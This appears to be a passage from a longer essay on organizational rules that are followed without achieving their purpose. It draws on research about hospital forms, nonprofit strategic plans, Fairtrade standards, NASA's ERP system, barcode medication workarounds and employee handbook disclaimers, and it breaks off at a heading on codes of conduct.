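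It would be simpler if organizations wrote down which rules they don't apply, but they rarely do. A manager who says openly that a practice is for show risks losing face and looking deceitful, especially if her superiors may believe in it. Christensen and colleagues point out that vague language also lets managers deny an interpretation that turns out badly. And many people couldn't write the list, because people can follow an unwritten rule without being able to state it.

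Writing down that people ignore a rule can defeat the rule's purpose. An owner who puts up No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence would be foolish to write a memo saying nobody needs to obey them, because the memo would be evidence of negligence. So the documents contain the rule but not the fact that people ignore it, which is a problem for any newcomer who learns the job mainly from documents, as an AI agent may.

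## Enforced rules that miss their purpose

People can come to follow a rule completely and still not achieve what its makers wanted. This is called *means-ends decoupling*, and it happened at the charity that planned its projects around a count of beneficiaries.

Enforcing a neglected rule closes the gap between policy and practice, but it can open another between practice and the rule's purpose. As long as nobody follows a rule, its faults do little harm, and people pursue its goal in their own ways. Once managers enforce it, its faults affect the work. Following the rule also takes time, often from what people were doing before, some of which may have been working.

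### An example: full compliance and no effect

Suppose a hospital requires nurses to fill in a fall-risk form for every patient they admit. For years they have done it for about 40 percent of patients. The managers of ten wards begin to enforce the rule, and soon nurses complete the form for everyone. On these wards, 240 patients fell in the six months before enforcement and 236 in the six months after.

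The form covers age, medication and earlier falls. Nearly everyone on wards full of elderly people scores as high-risk, and high-risk patients get a yellow wristband and a leaflet. The nurses could already see who was unsteady, and the form gives them nothing new to do about it. If the wards admit 1,000 patients a month and each form takes five minutes, the 600 extra forms take 50 hours of nursing time a month.

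An auditor who counts forms will call this a success. To find the problem, the hospital would have to do some of the following:

- Count falls from incident reports or X-rays, because the forms show only that nurses filled them in.
- Enforce the rule on five wards first and compare them with the other five. Otherwise a new floor or a bad flu season could hide an effect or look like one.
- Check each step between the rule and the goal. The form has to tell the nurse something, she has to act differently because of it, and what she does has to prevent falls. Here the first step already fails.
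- Ask patients and their families what changed.

The count of falls may not settle the matter. Two such half-years would typically differ by about 22 falls through chance alone (roughly the square root of 240 + 240). The figures therefore make a large effect, such as a third fewer falls, very unlikely, but they can't rule out a cut of a tenth, or 24 falls. Checking the steps is often quicker. A week on the wards would show whether any nurse does anything differently after filling in the form.

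### Why more monitoring can produce more of it

The term comes from Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), a review of research on decoupling. They argue that researchers were used to looking for rules that nobody follows, and so overlooked the more common and more consequential problem of rules that people follow to little effect.

Their explanation starts with changes outside organizations. Management science has spread, and outsiders demand more accountability and transparency in more areas, from protecting nature to employee morale. Keeping a policy only for show has become riskier. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), which summarizes the argument, says that people are now likely to see a gap between policy and practice as a moral failure, whereas it once helped an organization keep its legitimacy. Organizations therefore do more of what their policies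 require. But outsiders can usually check whether an organization holds the training or files the report much more easily than whether either does any good. Monitoring then raises compliance but may not improve results.

Bromley and Powell expect this mainly where results are hard to measure, where people inside the organization champion an outside cause, and where demands come from many uncoordinated sources. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes technology companies' ethics programs, with their published principles, toolkits and audits, as a good candidate.

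They predict three costs:

- **More complicated internal structures.** If an organization can't show that a practice works, it can at least document that it carries the practice out, and someone has to do the documenting. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, cite Michael Power's observation that organizations set up audit committees and hire internal auditors largely to manage the audits they undergo.
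- **Permanent reform.** When nobody can tell whether the last reform helped, there is always a case for another one.
- **Resources diverted from the main task,** like the 50 hours of nursing.

These are predictions, and the first two would be hard to measure because organizations also add departments and reforms for good reasons. A theoretical paper, *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026), suggests that controls could waste more effort together than is apparent from examining each one separately. Managers add controls one at a time, each to fix a real deficiency, but the controls can work against one another until much of the effort cancels out. The paper's calculations are illustrative and use no data from actual organizations.

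The "end" in means-ends decoupling is also ambiguous. Bromley and her co-authors count recycling and charitable giving by firms as examples, because these contribute little to a firm's main goal. But a recycling scheme that recycles a lot of paper has achieved its own purpose, even if it does nothing for sales. A scheme has the hospital's problem only if people follow it and it still recycles very little. Estimates of how often means-ends decoupling occurs depend a good deal on which of these cases a researcher counts.

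### Strategic plans in American nonprofits

The best numbers come from Bromley and colleagues' study of strategic plans, formal documents that set out an organization's goals for the next few years and how to reach them. They drew a random sample from the 7,106 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area and interviewed the leaders of 200. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first, and 80 of those leaders said enough about the plan for the researchers to classify what had happened.

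In 24 of the 80 organizations (30 percent), the plan changed nothing in the daily work. Some leaders couldn't find it, and one called it a doorstop. In 49 (61 percent), planning had become part of the routine, but the leaders weren't sure whether it helped the organization achieve its mission. The head of a youth group compared planning to "painting the Golden Gate Bridge" because it never stopped.

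Outside pressure doesn't explain the difference. Almost everyone in both groups had planned for what the researchers call opportunistic reasons, often because a funder wanted to see a plan. The groups differed more in how they went about it:

| | Plan stayed on the shelf (24) | Planning became routine (49) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader saw planning as an ordinary management tool | 4% | 22% |
| Staff, clients or others took part | 67% | 90% |
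| Organization planned at regular intervals | 38% | 69% |
| Leader had been there two years or less | 50% | 31% |

Involving more people seems to help a plan take hold, but a bad plan can take hold this way too.

In the study, organizations that carried out planning without knowing whether it worked were twice as common as those that ignored it. The 61 percent is not a failure rate, because the study did not measure the charities' services, and some of the 49 may have become better at their work through planning. The soup kitchen whose leader used the plan to ask whether the community still needed it was arguably using it very well. The coders also agreed on how to classify an organization's use of its plan only 74 percent of the time.

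### Wijen's trade-off

Bromley and Powell describe organizations that follow rules to little effect. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, makes a stronger claim, that the measures which get people to follow a rule can themselves prevent it from achieving its goal. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade, which certify that producers treat workers and the environment decently. The argument runs as follows:

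1. Some fields are opaque, meaning that observers struggle to see what people do, to connect it with results and to measure those results. Causes are tangled, producers work in many different ways, and buyers can't see how they behave. A banana looks the same however the grower treated the workers.
2. Opacity makes compliance unlikely. Well-meaning producers overlook what matters or copy the wrong neighbor, and others cheat because nobody will notice.
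3. Whoever runs the standard therefore needs concrete rules that are the same for everyone, strong rewards backed by inspection, and training in a single set of best practices. These raise compliance.
4. But tangled causes mean that solving one problem can create another, and varied conditions mean that one practice won't suit everyone. Uniform rules deal badly with both. They also stop producers from using better solutions of their own.

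Wijen's main example is the ban on child labor. Small farmers told critics of Fairtrade that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income and so make its children less likely to go to school. A farmer in Cameroon regarded the work as household chores. The critics also said that making farmers join cooperatives had strengthened the local cocoa bosses who exploited them. This testimony comes from a report by opponents of Fairtrade and records what farmers feared, but it doesn't show that fewer children went to school.

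Wijen proposes three remedies:

- Whoever writes the rules should work out their side effects first, with simulations or scenarios. In a very poor region, limiting children's hours and tasks and making employers provide schooling might do more good than a ban.
- Producers should come to share the goal, through careful selection, training and contact with one another, for example in farmers' clubs. They then need fewer rules, and the standard can safely give them more discretion.
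- A few core principles should apply to everyone, with local versions for different conditions. Small fisheries that keep little data need different rules from large ones. The coffee standard that Starbucks developed with Conservation International came out of field experiments in the growing countries.

He thinks these can reduce the trade-off but not remove it, because any discretion that helps an honest producer also helps a dishonest one.

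Wijen's article is theoretical, and research on whether sustainability standards work is mixed. Some studies he cites find a benefit, while others find a modest benefit, none or harm. His argument also fits some rules better than others. When the Chinese toy factories began to pay the legal minimum wage, workers got more money, which was the purpose of the rule. Requiring farmers to join a cooperative is meant to make them less poor, but there are several uncertain steps between the two. Strict enforcement can go wrong more easily when a rule is further from its goal. Wijen accepts a similar limit, noting that strict drug testing need not undermine fair play in athletics, where results are relatively easy to observe.

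#### Is it really decoupling?

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, objected to the concept itself. They had studied how banks' own talk led them to commit to the Equator Principles. They argued that decoupling is about meaning, specifically how an organization appears to people whose approval it needs. Whether a policy works is, in their view, a question of effectiveness, which other theories already address by asking whether an organization's methods suit its circumstances. They also thought that the concept wrongly treats goals as fixed, since people often discover what they want by seeing what they are able to do.

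They also found the trade-off too static. A firm that adopts a standard for show can become morally entrapped, as they had argued happened to the banks. On this view, a period of not following the rule can eventually lead the firm to the rule's goal, because the firm and its critics use that time to work out what the goal requires.

Wijen answered both criticisms in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra* (2015). He had already partly addressed the second in a footnote to his original article, where he conceded that firms that adopt a policy for show tend to carry it out eventually, and that regular exposure to a goal leads people to accept it. He wrote much less in the article about how the goal itself might change in the process.

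The theoretical objection matters little to a manager deciding whether to enforce a rule, because whether people follow the rule and whether it works are separate questions, whatever theory each belongs to. The point about goals matters more in practice, because anyone who checks a rule against its purpose has to decide whose purpose to use. If the hospital adopted its form to satisfy an insurer, the form achieves that purpose.

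### Companies that mostly avoided the problem

Wijen's argument implies that organizations do better when they let people adapt a policy to local conditions. Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024), in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, compared two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, all multinationals that faced similar outside pressure and were given invented names. They used 81 interviews, nearly all with managers, and 70 reports, news articles and web posts to identify 13 social and environmental initiatives that the companies had clearly carried out.

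To decide whether an initiative had worked, the researchers compared managers' views with those of the intended beneficiaries or groups speaking for them. In three cases the managers thought the initiative had worked and the beneficiaries didn't, and the researchers sided with the beneficiaries.

Five of seven initiatives worked at SouthMining and WaterCo, compared with one of six at NorthMining and TobaCo. SouthMining and WaterCo left much of the work to local managers, who found out what each place needed and changed the program to suit it. For its HIV program, for instance, SouthMining consulted the community a good deal. NorthMining and TobaCo set standards at the top and concentrated on getting every site to meet them.

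NorthMining is an extreme case of a company following rules without achieving their purpose. It partnered with regional authorities in a developing country so that local people would benefit from its mine. The authorities were corrupt, and the money left the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died. The company's head of legal affairs said, "we obeyed all the laws, we paid all the taxes."

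The study has two weaknesses. The researchers already knew which initiatives had failed when they looked for the reasons, which makes it easier to find a pattern. They may be right that a lack of local knowledge explains the two failures at the better companies, for example, but they were looking for that explanation. The initiatives also differed in difficulty. Doctors know that antiretroviral drugs work, but nobody has a reliable way to end child labor on tobacco farms, so TobaCo might have failed whatever its approach.

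Good rules can help, and so can the freedom to depart from them. Athanasopoulou and colleagues cite a quantitative study by Olsen and colleagues (2022), in which companies with better and more mature policies were less likely to have the problem. They also cite Dick and Coule (2020), who found that charities were more likely to achieve their goals when they could justify not complying with accepted but dysfunctional requirements.

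Flexibility also has a drawback because outsiders find experiments harder to evaluate than a uniform standard, as Athanasopoulou and colleagues acknowledge. From a distance, a company that adapts its policy at every site looks much like one that ignores it, so monitoring that leads to penalties for ignoring a policy may also discourage companies from adapting it.

### Why organizations keep rules that don't work

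Dick (2015), in *From Rational Myth to Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?*, studied a policy on part-time working in the British police. The policy led to only a marginal increase in part-time posts, according to *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (2022), a systematic review. Dick starts from the usual view that a policy with little benefit is hard to sustain unless people believe it is useful, relevant and important.

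Dick attributes its survival to what sociologists call the *latent functions*, or unintended effects, of carrying it out. Her other work on part-time police officers suggests how this might happen. *Between a rock and a hard place* (2004), a case study of one force, found that managers and part-timers had needs and expectations that were hard to reconcile. *To See Ourselves As Others See Us?* (2015) describes part-time officers who felt guilty and suspected that they were failing in their professional duty. If officers blame themselves when part-time work goes badly, few people will blame the policy or the way the police organize shifts. The force can go on offering part-time work, and the difficulties of that work seem to confirm that policing is a full-time job.

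A simpler explanation is that the people who could drop the rule never see its results. Athanasopoulou and colleagues summarize research by Stål and Corvellec (2022), who found that managers notice the gap less when different parts of the organization are responsible for the policy and its goal. When the two are separated in time, the gap seems legitimate, presumably because the results are always still to come. Toma, Janssens and De Cock, in *Diversity decoupling in top European corporations*, examined what the 50 largest European organizations published about diversity in 2023 and found broad commitments, fragmented initiatives and few meaningful measures. Companies may keep better figures internally, but an organization that doesn't measure a rule's results can enforce it for years without learning that it isn't achieving its purpose.

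The evidence is thin outside a few areas. The 2022 review covered 60 articles on decoupling published between 2000 and 2021. Many of them dealt with sustainability and social standards, and the review called for research in other opaque fields, such as joint research and development projects.

### Three ways a followed rule can fail

A manager who finds that a rule has no effect needs to know why, because the right response depends on it. The rule may never have worked. It may have worked once, until conditions changed. Or it may have worked only because people didn't apply it to every case its wording covers. The hospital could have one of each, all meant to prevent falls:

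| What is wrong with the rule | Example | What the records would show | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never worked | The fall-risk form | Even before enforcement, wards that used the form had as many falls as wards that didn't | Drop it or find a better one |
| It has outlived its purpose | Nurses check every bed's brakes each night, a rule older than beds that lock themselves | Wards that followed the rule used to have fewer falls, but the difference vanished when the new beds came | Retire it |
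| It worked because of exceptions | No patient may get out of bed without a nurse | Falls rise when enforcement begins, mainly among patients whom nurses used to exempt | Bring back the exceptions or write them into the rule |

Rules are especially likely to outlive their purpose when conditions keep changing. Wijen gives the example of fixed fishing quotas, which can do harm because fish migrate. He also quotes Dietz, Ostrom and Stern's warning that fixed rules "place too much confidence in the current state of knowledge." Such a rule often has a good record, and people who remember that record will defend the rule.

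Enforcing the rule against getting out of bed without a nurse, by contrast, does harm. Once nurses stop letting steady patients walk to the bathroom alone, as they always had, these patients lose strength lying in bed, and some get tired of waiting and go anyway. The rule still protects patients who can't stand. If managers see only that falls have gone up, they may conclude that the rule was always useless and abolish it, and then the frail patients will fall as well.

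Fairtrade's ban on child labor may have a similar fault, if farmers are right that it covers ordinary chores as well as exploitation. The teacher grades in Kraft and Gilmour's school district may be another case, since grading every beginner strictly could drive out people who would have become good teachers.

This fault is easy to miss before enforcement starts, because exceptions are rarely recorded. Nurses don't write down that they let a steady patient walk to the bathroom, so the hospital's records from those years show a rule in force and few falls, which looks like good evidence for applying the rule to everyone. To learn about the exceptions, a manager would have to ask the nurses which patients they had been letting up, and they would have to trust her enough to say.

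## Software that enforces the formal procedure

When a manager starts to enforce a neglected rule, staff can tell her which cases it doesn't fit. Many organizations now leave part of the enforcement to software, which can't record such an objection unless someone has built a field for it. The best-studied examples are purchasing and finance systems and the scanners nurses use to check medicines.

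An *enterprise resource planning* (ERP) system is a software package that runs an organization's purchasing, finance, staffing and other functions through one database, so a clerk who records a delivery in the warehouse also updates the accounts. According to Markus and Tanis, the largest organizations were slow to adopt these packages until versions for networks of smaller computers appeared in the mid-1990s. Sales then rose sharply as companies realized that their old programs might fail in the year 2000.

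An ERP system turns a written procedure into conditions that a user has to meet:

- A clerk can't save a record while a required field is empty.
- Steps have a fixed order, so nobody can record a delivery against an order that doesn't exist.
- An approval lock holds up a transaction until someone with the right authority releases it from his or her own account.

Kallinikos argues in *Deconstructing Information Packages* that these software packages assume people act by following procedures and an organization is a long series of transactions. This describes a procedure manual well, but it leaves out the favors and trust people relied on while nobody enforced the manual.

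Installing an ERP system is recoupling only where the organization sets it up to enforce rules it already had. Vendors also build in their own procedures, which are new rules to the staff who encounter them. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center moved an existing written rule into software. By October 2004 it had replaced the approval requirements in an appendix to its purchasing instruction, *Initiating Procurement Requisitions*, with "release strategies", which are approval locks set up in SAP, its ERP package.

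### One purchase order

Suppose a research center's manual requires a budget holder to approve any purchase over $2,500 before the order goes out. For years, engineers have ordered by phone without waiting for approval. The part arrives the next day, and the budget holder signs the week's forms on Friday. She trusts the engineers and can talk to anyone who makes a bad purchase.

The center then installs an ERP system and sets it up with the same rule. An engineer who needs a $4,200 valve now has to go through these steps:

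1. He enters the item, price, supplier and budget code. The system rejects the request if any of them is missing.
2. Because the price is over $2,500, the system sends the request to the budget holder and issues no order number.
3. She releases the request, and the system issues the number.
4. The supplier ships the valve. It won't ship without an order number, because the center has said it won't pay an invoice that lacks one.
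5. A storekeeper records the delivery, and the accounts office pays once the order, delivery and invoice agree.

The rule's wording hasn't changed, but the engineer now needs approval before buying the valve. The center knows about the $4,200 before anyone commits it, which was presumably the point of the rule. However, the engineer can no longer buy a valve when the budget holder is away.

An employee may need supplies for a test on Thursday when the manager who must approve the order in the software is at a conference until Monday. He can postpone the test or use a *workaround*, a way of getting the work done that avoids or bends a rule or system without openly rejecting it. For example, he can enter two orders of $2,100 each, ask her for her password over the phone, or persuade the supplier to ship now and enter the order on Monday. After a few weeks of this, he will probably want another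 workaround, his own spreadsheet to track what he has actually bought.

### What happened at NASA

In 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, warned that NASA's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system might fall far short of providing meaningful, reliable and timely information. NASA planned to finish the system by 2009 at a total cost of over $800 million, according to GAO's *Business Modernization* (2007).

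Berente and Yoo (2012), in *Institutional Contradictions and Loose Coupling*, studied the months just after NASA switched the system on. They found that staff drew on several *institutional logics*, which are shared ideas about what an organization is for and how its people should behave. The system came with the logic of managerial rationalism. When this contradicted the other logics, staff loosened the link between parts of their work and the practices the system implied, which let them satisfy both sets of demands.

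Berente and Yoo identify four forms of this loose coupling: temporal, material, procedural and interpretive. The engineer with the valve could probably use all four. He could order now and enter the order later, keep his real figures outside the system, follow different steps from the official ones, or fill in a field but mean something else by it.

How such arrangements develop seems to depend on who or what connects the work to the system. *Alignment or Drift?* (Berente, Yoo and Lyytinen, 2008) covers the four years after the switch. Where a person or another piece of software connected the two, the work and the system adapted to each other and could reach a stable state that was good for both NASA and its staff. An assistant who turns engineers' requests into correct entries would be an example. Where the link depended on how users interpreted the system, practice drifted, which gave people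 flexibility but could weaken management's control and make the data less meaningful.

Berente, Lyytinen and colleagues (2016), in *Routines as Shock Absorbers During Organizational Transformation*, followed purchasing and project management at NASA over time and concluded that the agency gained integration and control because its local units were not completely integrated or controlled. Local routines kept adjusting and absorbed mismatches between the ERP system and local practice that could have destabilized the system. This is nearly the opposite of the usual assumption that such mismatches undermine integration and control.

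This is plausible but hard to establish from one agency. NASA didn't run a second system under strict local compliance, so it is unknown whether that would have failed. The studies also share authors and a setting, so they don't independently confirm one another.

Some of the control at NASA may have been for show. In 2004 the agency used the system to introduce Full Cost, an accounting method that assigns costs to activities. Berente, Gal and Yoo (2010), in *Dressage, control, and enterprise systems*, suggest that some elements of Full Cost existed to satisfy disciplinary requirements. They call such demonstrative control "dressage", a term borrowed from Michel Foucault. If they are right, an organization can build a ceremonial rule into its software, and staff who could have ignored the rule on paper then have to fill in the fields even if nobody uses the result.

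### Users who avoided a system and then reinvented it

*Enacting Integrated Information Technology* (Boudreau and Robey 2005) reports a case study of an ERP system in a large government agency. The system was meant to transform the agency, which organizations often expect of ERP because they assume it constrains what people can do. At first, users avoided the system as much as possible, which Boudreau and Robey call inertia. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter 2014), drawing on the same study, adds that many users went to few or no sessions when training was voluntary, and that many kept filling in paper forms and left data entry to "power users".

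Later the users worked with the system more seriously, but in ways its designers had not intended. Robey (2003), presenting the study at a seminar, called this reinvention. The users had developed these ways of working through improvised learning. For example, one user entered a credit card payment in the field for a statistical code, where it would have turned up in any later analysis of those codes. The user assumed that the system had no place for such payments, though Alter allows that it may have had one.

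Managers can easily mistake reinvention for acceptance. Those who only counted transactions would have seen use of the system rise and might have concluded that the agency was now following its procedures.

### Bar codes on hospital wards

Many hospitals require nurses to scan a bar code on each medicine and another on the patient's wristband. Software compares them with the doctor's order and raises an alert if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong. A nurse can override the alert, or give the medicine without scanning it, but has to enter a reason.

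Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five hospitals between 2003 and 2006 for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). They watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff, attended meetings, joined one hospital's formal analysis of what could go wrong, and examined a month of override logs from four of the hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, they recorded a medicine as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they changed or added a step, such as scanning one package twice instead of scanning two.

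Koppel and colleagues also identified 31 probable causes:

| Where the cause lies | Number of causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | 12 | The pharmacy sends a 10 mg tablet for a 20 mg dose |
| Technology | 11 | The scanner's battery dies |
| Task | 3 | Scanning is slower than other methods |
| Surroundings | 3 | The drug is in a refrigerator far from the scanner |
| Patient | 2 | The patient is asleep or refuses |

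Some nurses attached copies of patients' bar codes to doorjambs, carts or their belts. Some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms, so a nurse would scan the wristband inside while any warning about a wrong patient appeared on a screen in the hallway. Some medicines wouldn't scan because someone had covered the bar code with a label reminding staff to scan it.

In the logs, nurses had overridden the system for 10.3 percent of medicines and 4.2 percent of patient identifications. These figures don't measure how common workarounds were, because some workarounds don't involve an override. The hospital can see from an override that something went wrong. But if a nurse scans a copy of the wristband on the doorjamb, the software records a valid scan and can't tell whether she is at the right bed.

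Even the honest entries were often uninformative. For 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides, the only reason recorded was that the bar code would not scan, with no indication of whether the fault lay in the bar code, the scanner or something else.

The scanners also did a lot of good. In one year at the four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change what they were doing, for instance by fetching a different medicine. That was nearly four such alerts for every 1,000 scans of a medicine or patient.

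Koppel and colleagues did not measure harm to patients or find out which workarounds caused the most errors. Nurses also knew that someone was watching them give medicines, which probably made them more careful. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a later study in four Dutch hospitals, used disguised observation to avoid this problem.

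Recent research suggests that the difficulties persist. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, finds that scanning improves accuracy and consistency, but that a poor fit with clinical work, interruptions and incomplete documentation easily undo the benefit. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, describe the tension nurses feel when they use workarounds to be a "good nurse."

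### What workarounds do to the records

Alter drew on more than 300 articles to describe how workarounds arise. Someone sees an obstacle to a goal, thinks of ways past it, weighs their costs, benefits and risks, and chooses one or gives up. The risks include getting caught, so monitoring should affect both whether people use a workaround and which one they choose. A system that blocks empty fields and missing approvals gives people a reason to prefer workarounds that fill the fields.

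Alter adjusted his model until it fitted the examples he had found, so the fit is weak evidence for it. He also found no accounts of workarounds that people had considered but not attempted. A manager therefore can't use the model to estimate how often people look for a way around a rule but end up following it.

Four types of workaround matter most for the records:

| Workaround | What is wrong with the records | What could reveal it |
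|---|---|---|
| False or placeholder data | Every field is full, but true and false entries look the same | Odd patterns, such as many orders just under the approval limit |
| Shadow spreadsheet | The official figures are late or incomplete, and disagree with the ones people use | Asking staff which figures they rely on |
| Shared login | The action is right, but the name attached to it may be wrong | An account that is active while its owner is on leave |
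| After-the-fact entry | The times and order of events are wrong, and some entries never appear | Dates on outside documents, such as a supplier's delivery notes |

**False data** can be trivial or dangerous. One ERP system could not issue an order for zero dollars, so staff entered five dollars whenever a supplier gave them something free. Two hundred free samples would appear as $1,000 of orders. In nursing homes, an ordering system blocked excessive doses of medicine to prevent poisoning. Instead of asking the pharmacist or doctor, staff entered several smaller doses that added up to the full amount, just as the $4,200 valve was split into two orders.

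Staff often keep shadow spreadsheets because they don't trust the official data. Alter mentions a community college where many people counted by hand to check the computer's figures. The spreadsheet may well be more accurate than the official data, but nobody else can see it, and the person who keeps it may leave. Once a department plans from its own spreadsheet, it also has less reason to correct errors in the official system.

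Shared logins save time. Alter cites reports of medical, accounting and factory staff who log on once and let their co-workers use the session. This defeats any rule that requires two people, such as a rule that whoever requests a purchase may not approve it. One person can do both steps while the records show two people.

Entering records after the fact removes a check that depended on timing. A clinician who writes notes on paper to type in later may lose the paper or forget to enter them. People can also delay entry on purpose. Some British hospitals registered ambulance patients only when staff were ready to see them, which would make the recorded wait shorter than the real one.

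### Do workarounds save the system or empty it?

The NASA studies are the best support for tolerating workarounds. No designer can foresee every case, and a system that allowed no workarounds for its mistakes could stop the work altogether. Some workarounds also correct for software errors. Alter cites a 1986 study of engineering analysts who knew their program gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they entered the pipes as cold and got usable results.

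Managers often know about workarounds and want them. Alter gives the example of companies that need new billing plans to compete but whose software can't handle them. A workaround can also show how to improve the official procedure. According to *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, co-workers who see or hear of a workaround may adopt it, and with suitable governance it can become official practice.

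The argument against enforcing procedures with software is that workarounds can bring back the old gap between policy and practice and make it harder to see. At the research center, an auditor could once find approval signatures dated after the delivery. The new system holds an approval for every order, including orders the engineer released with the budget holder's password. Organizations have long benefited from outsiders who don't look closely, but here even outsiders who examined the records closely could find nothing wrong.

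Alter describes something similar in child welfare. One service had seven days to complete each assessment, which was often too short for complicated cases. It created a category, Review Initial Assessment, which hid that work on those cases was still going on. Social workers at another agency logged some cases as completed while holding them for further review. Their clients may have been better off, but anyone judging by the figures would have concluded that seven days was enough.

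Some workarounds also outlast the problem that caused them. Engineers at one factory installed a temporary manual procedure while they sorted out a new grinding machine. The operators came to depend on it and stopped the engineers from removing it, so the factory never fully used the machine. King and Azad (2014), in *Feral Systems as Institutional Phenomena*, suggest that computer workarounds persist when pressure from outside the organization clashes with the needs of daily work and staff have the power to keep the two separate, in which case better training won't remove the workarounds.

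Both arguments can be right, because some rules protect people through the record they produce and others through a check at a particular moment. If headquarters needs to know the month's spending, an order that the engineer enters four days late does little harm, provided he enters it before the month ends. The scan at the bedside has to happen before the patient swallows the medicine, so a late scan is a serious failure even if the record is perfect. The approval for the valve is in between, since a late approval still gives the center accurate figures but no chance to refuse.

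It also matters whether staff can talk openly about workarounds. Koppel and colleagues say that the workarounds in the hospitals they studied were neither rare nor secret, and that committees routinely discussed them. Changes to the software and hospital policy then reduced several of them. A hospital that punished every workaround would probably have heard about fewer of them and had less information for fixing the causes.

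### How software differs from a human enforcer

Principals have limited time to enforce a grading scale, and those Kraft and Gilmour studied gave fewer low grades partly because each one took so much work. Software can refuse the thousandth request with almost no extra work for the organization, and the user has to deal with the refusal. The approval rule therefore applies to every purchase from the first day, including those the budget holder would have let through without a check. The organization misses the slow start in which a human enforcer would learn which cases the rule fits badly.

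Software also can't overlook a rule in return for cooperation, as managers at Gouldner's gypsum plant did with some rules. One advantage is that it delays the director's friend as readily as anyone else. Another is that a manager can't easily use it to punish one employee for a rule that everyone breaks. But the bargaining moves to the people who hold passwords, set approval limits or type in other people's forms. A budget holder who lends out her password is granting the same kind of leniency at greater risk to herself, because her name is on the approval.

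Resistance may also be quieter when software, rather than a person, enforces the rules. Teachers at Costen had a principal to blame and built a shared account of her. Boudreau and Robey's users had no such person to confront, and they avoided the database and later adapted it to their needs. That resembles the way the toy factories dealt with distant auditors. A calm rollout is therefore poor evidence that people are following the procedure.

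The most important difference is that software can check only what someone enters. A budget holder who walks through the laboratory may notice that the valve is already in place, and a head nurse may see the wristbands on the doorjamb. The software has no information about either. Unlike agents that read written policy, it also can't weigh a reason given in plain words. It can ensure that every order has an approval, but not that the budget holder gave it.

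An organization therefore needs evidence from outside the system to know whether people follow its rule. The research center could compare the dates on suppliers' delivery notes with the order dates in the system. If valves regularly arrive before their orders are entered, engineers are still phoning the supplier.

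## Withdrawing commitments that become enforceable

An organization about to be held to a rule it has kept for show can also remove or soften the rule. This closes the gap between rule and practice without changing how anyone works. Only an organization that chose the rule can do this. An employer can rewrite its handbook, and an oil company can take a commitment off its website, but a toy factory can't change the legal minimum wage.

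### A simple model

Suppose an organization publishes a promise that it does not practise. The promise brings a benefit B, such as customers' trust. With probability p, somebody holds the organization to it, causing a loss L from damages, fines and embarrassment. The organization benefits from keeping the promise on paper as long as B is greater than p times L.

Let B be 10 and L be 100. When p is 0.01, the expected loss is 1 and the organization has a net gain of 9. Then a court ruling or a new law raises p to 0.5, and the expected loss rises to 50. Instead of carrying on as before, the organization can comply at cost C, withdraw the promise and so remove both the benefit and the risk, or reword it. Suppose vaguer wording keeps half the benefit and cuts p to 0.02.

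| Response when p = 0.5 | Calculation | Result if C = 6 | Result if C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 10 − 50 | −40 | −40 |
| Comply | 10 − C | 4 | −20 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reword | 5 − 2 | 3 | 3 |

The organization keeps its promise unless compliance is expensive, in which case it makes the wording vaguer, or withdraws the promise if no vaguer wording is available.

The choice between complying and withdrawing depends only on whether C is smaller than B, so p and L don't affect it. Multiplying the fine by ten makes pretending to comply a worse option, but it doesn't make compliance more attractive relative to withdrawal. That requires lowering the cost of compliance, making the promise more valuable, or attaching a cost to withdrawal.

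The model leaves out the people the promise was meant to protect. It also assumes that the organization knows p, though p is usually a guess.

### Employee handbooks

Most American employees work "at will," so their employer can dismiss them at any time and for almost any reason. Many employers nevertheless hand out manuals that describe warnings, hearings and grounds for dismissal. In the 1980s state courts began to treat some of these manuals as contracts. New Jersey's supreme court did so in 1985, in a case against the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. In the same opinion, the court explained that employers could avoid this result simply by stating prominently that the manual contained no promises.

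The Illinois Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion two years later in *Duldulao*. Park districts and other Illinois employers then began adding disclaimers to their employee manuals, according to *Here's a Disclaimer about Employee Manuals*. The practice is now routine. The Texas Workforce Commission's *Disclaimers* page advises employers to state that the handbook is not a contract, and notes that the at-will disclaimer often appears at both the beginning and the end of the handbook.

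An employer can reword a commitment by adding a disclaimer to its manual. The procedures stay in the manual, and managers may go on following them, but employees can no longer insist on them. In 2005 a Texas appeals court rejected an employee's claim to vacation time that appeared only in a manual with a disclaimer. Other courts have ignored disclaimers. Judges who side with the employer tend to ask what it intended, while those who side with the employee ask what the manual led staff to expect.

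An organization also may not be able to withdraw a commitment from existing employees. Holy Cross Hospital in Illinois issued a handbook with a discharge policy and added a disclaimer twelve years later. According to Lorman's *The Contract Disclaimer And How Duldulao And Doyle Affect Your Company*, the state's supreme court held in 1999 that the change did not bind employees who already had the original handbook, because the hospital had given them nothing in exchange. The hospital could withdraw the promise only for new staff.

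### Codes of conduct

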